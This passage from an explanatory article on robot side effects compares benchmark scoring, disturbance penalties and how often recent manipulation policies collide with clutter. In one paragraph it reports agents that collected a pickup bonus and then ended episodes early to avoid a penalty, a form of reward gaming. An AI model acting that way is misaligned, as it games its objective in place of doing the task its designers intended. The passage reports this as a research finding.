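| Policy (illustrative) | Target-only: cup at 40 cm | Strict: cup at 40 cm, vase still at 25 cm | Average movement of the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, usually pushes | 95 | 20 | 15 cm |
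| B, usually lifts | 80 | 75 | 1 cm |

Policy A leads by 15 points on the target-only score and trails by 55 on the strict one. The average movement can also mislead, since an average of 1 cm could come from five moves of 20 cm or a hundred of 1 cm. Under a strict score with a tolerance of 1 cm, a vase that slid 2 cm would count the same as one that broke.

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) tests agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. An agent first explores a room in its goal state. The researchers then change the position of one to five objects, or how far open they are, and the agent has to restore the room. Its *fixed strict* score is the share of misplaced objects that it put right, but the score is 0 if any object that started in the right place ends up in the wrong one. For example, an agent that fixes three of four misplaced objects scores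 75%. If it also moves a kettle from the right place to the wrong counter, it scores 0.

An agent that does nothing also scores 0, so this score can't distinguish harmless failure from making a mess. A second measure, *energy remaining*, can. It is the total error across all objects at the end divided by the total error at the start, so doing nothing gives 1. The results below are for rooms the learned agents had not trained in. Both learned agents could see the current view and the goal view at every step.

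| Agent | Fixed strict | Energy remaining | Objects changed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by imitation | 6.3% | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Learned from reward | 5.3% | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Hand-written expert with full access to the simulator | 91.2% | 0.09 | 2.3 |

The imitating agent has the better strict score of the two learned agents, but on average it left rooms further from the goal than they were at the start. Later work kept the strict score, and *SplatR* (2024) reports 36.35% on it, with complete success in 3.85% of runs. By contrast, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes another simulated competition, TDW-Transport, in which the objective was to transport as many objects as possible in a fixed number of steps.

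*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures disturbance separately from success. The benchmark has 100 simulated household activities whose goals are logical conditions, much like STRIPS goals. The success score depends on those conditions, while *kinematic disarrangement*, one of the efficiency measures, is how much objects have moved. Some tasks require movement, such as collecting misplaced items, so the figure means little without a comparison. The benchmark's 500 human demonstrations in virtual reality can provide one.

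The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge doesn't list disarrangement among its scores. Its *Evaluation and Rules* rank entries by the share of goal conditions they satisfy, averaged over 100 tasks. The 2025 *Challenge Leaderboard* also used the share of goals completed. A robot that breaks a vase therefore loses no points unless the goal mentions the vase. The 2026 rules break ties using simulated time, distance travelled and hand movement, all of which would probably favour pushing the cup rather than lifting it.

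### What it costs to disturb less

An older experiment measured this cost directly. Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot to find an object in a kitchen, pick it up and carry it to a given position. The robot received depth images and the coordinates of its goal, which said nothing about the other objects. The original reward also ignored them, so Ni and colleagues added a penalty:

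$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t).$$

Here r_t is the original reward, and d_t is the total distance, in metres, of all the other objects from their starting positions. λ is 15, so moving a chair 10 cm from its starting position lowers the reward by 1.5, and putting it back raises the reward by the same amount. Apart from a small discount on later rewards, the penalties over a whole run add up to −λ times the final value of d_t. This is the leave-unchanged reading with the starting state as its baseline.

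A test run counted as a success without disturbance if the other objects ended up less than about 1 cm from their starting positions in total. The table averages results from five training runs, tested in new kitchens with new target objects. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Successes that disturbed something |
|---|---|---|---|
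| Earlier design, no penalty | 61.7% | 29.8% | 52% |
| Improved design, no penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 57% |
| Improved design, penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% | 42% |
| Improved design, penalty added later | 80.1% | 46.5% | 42% |

Adding the penalty later reduced success by 2.6 points and raised undisturbed success by 11, compared with the improved design without a penalty. The two scores therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, as in the illustrative table. Between the first two rows, success rose by 21 points but undisturbed success rose by less than 6, so a target-only score can also exaggerate progress.

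The timing of the penalty mattered far more than its direct effect. Ni and colleagues trained 20 agents with the penalty from the start, including versions with extra learning tasks, and 16 of them succeeded less than 10% of the time. These agents usually picked up the target, which earned a bonus, and then ended the run within a few steps to avoid hitting anything. The SafeLife agents that stopped moving when the penalty was too large had a similar problem. Letting the robot learn the task before adding the penalty avoided this problem, and the two stages together took no more training than the comparison without a penalty.

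Even the better-trained robot disturbed something in about two of every five successful runs. Ni and colleagues report a success rate of around 80% when they allowed up to two disturbed objects, so few successful runs disturbed more than two. The rate was about the same when they allowed a total movement of just under a metre, which is enough for a vase to fall to the floor.

In about 5% of runs, the robot moved an object and then returned it roughly to its starting place. A penalty based on the starting state should lead to this behavior, which is useful when something blocks the way.

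### How often recent policies touch other objects

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language-action models. They generated 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 extra objects around the target. They left gaps between the objects and checked that the robot could reach the target without rearranging the scene. Any contact with an extra object counted as a collision.

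| Policy | Success in original scenes | Success in clutter | Success in clutter without contact | Cluttered runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |
| OpenVLA (some tasks only) | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 59.0% |
| Octo (some tasks only) | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 86.7% |

CogACT and π0 touched another object in about four out of five successful runs. In clutter, π0 beats SpatialVLA by 23 points on ordinary success but by only about 1 point when contact counts as failure. These figures include light touches that may do no harm, so they are not comparable with Ni and colleagues' measure, which requires an object to have moved.

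Avoiding contact with other objects doesn't necessarily make a robot less successful. Based on the table, CogACT succeeded in about 80% of the cluttered runs in which it touched nothing extra and 43% of the runs in which it did. The figures are 58% and 45% for π0, and 27% and 23% for SpatialVLA. Easier scenes probably explain part of these differences, so they don't show that the contact caused the failures.

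Rasouli and colleagues also tested two versions of π0 on a real arm in 216 scenes, after fine-tuning both on demonstrations. One learned only from scenes without extra objects, and the other also learned from 45 cluttered scenes for each of four skills.

| Extra training for π0 | Success | Success without contact | Runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncluttered scenes | 47% | 33% | 38% |
| Uncluttered and cluttered scenes | 65% | 48% | 27% |

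The cluttered demonstrations improved all three results but required more data collection. Among successful trials, the share without contact rose only from about 70% to 74%, so most of the gain in contact-free success came from completing the task more often. One sixth of the test scenes contained no extra objects to hit, which lowered both contact rates.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five learned policies in 1,000 simulated scenes where a robot had to pick up a target with other objects packed around it. Success rates ranged from 2.8% (π0) to 18.0% (DreamZero). They fell by more than half when five or more objects were near the target, compared with none.

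Guru and colleagues watched 611 runs of this task by three of the policies, π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, and gave each run one label.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched no object that it could grasp | 177 | 29% |
| Touched or grasped the wrong object | 157 | 26% |
| Reached the target but failed to grasp it | 159 | 26% |
| Failed because it hit clutter on the way | 26 | 4% |
| Lifted the target | 92 | 15% |

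Lifting the target is the only requirement for success, so a robot that knocks over a mug and then lifts the target counts as successful, and the 4% is not a collision rate. This helps explain why the figure is so far below the contact rates in Rasouli and colleagues' tests. Guru and colleagues also used a simple planner to confirm that each scene was solvable. They note that the planner may knock objects over on its way, so a scene could pass this check even if the planner's solution did so.

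Automatic video scoring isn't yet a reliable way to measure side effects. Guru and colleagues used several models that interpret images to label the same runs. Gemini 3.1 detected 1 of the 26 collisions with clutter, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 detected 3. Each model was given only eight frames from a run, so some collisions may have happened between frames. In a simulator, comparing the objects' positions before and after the run is more reliable.

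### Indifference, poor perception and clumsy control

A robot may hit a vase because its training gave it no reason to avoid the vase, because it failed to see or recognize the vase, or because its arm didn't go where it should have. These causes need different remedies, since a penalty can correct the first but won't help much if the robot never sees the vase.

Ni and colleagues' comparison provides the best evidence of indifference. The share of successes that disturbed something fell from 57% without the penalty to 42% with it. The robot had the same camera, arm and possible actions in both cases, so the change in reward must have caused the drop. The remaining 42% could reflect poor perception, clumsy control, or a penalty that the robot hadn't fully learned to act on.

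Indifference can also cause poor perception, because a robot with no reason to avoid chairs has little reason to look for them. Ni and colleagues noticed that earlier agents hit things they couldn't see or steer around, so they added camera tilt and extra arm rotations. After training with the penalty, their best robot almost always began by tilting its camera down. It did better on validation scenes with the additions, but Ni and colleagues tested them together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

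Room rearrangement comes closer to isolating perception. The goal specifies every object, so the agent is penalized for disturbing any of them. The setup also largely rules out clumsiness, because the agent picks up and places objects with single commands, and steps that would cause a collision aren't carried out. The imitating agent didn't need to remember the goal, since it could compare the two views directly. It still left new rooms worse than it found them on average, although it slightly improved the rooms it had trained in, where its energy remaining was 0.93. This is consistent with a failure to recognize which objects were out of place in unfamiliar rooms. However, energy remaining also rises when the agent moves a misplaced object further from its goal, so some of the increase may not come from disturbing objects that were already in place.

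Guru and colleagues' failure labels are also evidence of poor perception. The robot went for the wrong object six times as often as it failed by hitting clutter, and in the more crowded scenes wrong-object failures accounted for almost all of the drop in success. But the wrong-object label requires only contact, so some of these failures may have been accidental bumps. The 159 failed grasps show that control is weak as well, though failing to grip the right cup is not itself a side effect. In Bui and colleagues' pushing experiments, the gripper clipped neighbouring blocks, which is a clearer example of clumsiness.

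The contact rates in *Distracted Robot* combine collisions with different causes. A robot that grasps a screwdriver instead of a spoon counts as colliding, and so does one that brushes the screwdriver while reaching for the spoon. Rasouli and colleagues suggest that SpatialVLA collided less because its design emphasizes spatial understanding, but the policies differ in many other ways. Training on cluttered scenes doesn't identify the cause either, because those demonstrations help a policy recognize the target among other objects and also show it people reaching past things without hitting them.

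### From instructions to masked images

Most of these recent policies follow written instructions, and none of the tests varied a goal mask. An instruction such as "pick up the apple" leaves the vase unspecified, as a mask of 0 would, so the contact rates show how often policies trained on demonstrations touch objects their goal leaves out. Poor control should carry over to a policy that follows masked images, since it would use the same arm in the same crowded space. Failures to notice an obstacle should carry over too, because masking the goal doesn't change the live camera view.

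Confusion about the target may not carry over to policies given goal images. A goal image can show exactly which can the user wants, whereas a robot given the words "7UP can" must connect them with an appearance. In one of Rasouli and colleagues' examples, the robot picked up a can of spam instead. A policy given an image could still confuse two similar cans, but the rate might be quite different.

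An instruction also differs from a mask because it doesn't mention the vase, while a mask marks the vase's region as unspecified. A policy could learn to respond to that mark. Ni and colleagues' robot is closer to the masked case, because its goal was a position for one object and its designers could state how much the other objects mattered. The experiment is older, but its results are better evidence about a masked reward than the contact rates of the language-driven policies.

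Adding "don't touch the vase" to the instruction may not stop a language-following policy from touching it. Guru and colleagues asked robots to pick up objects by a suitable part, such as the handle of a hot pan. The robots succeeded roughly half as often as when any grip counted, and naming the handle in the instruction made little difference.
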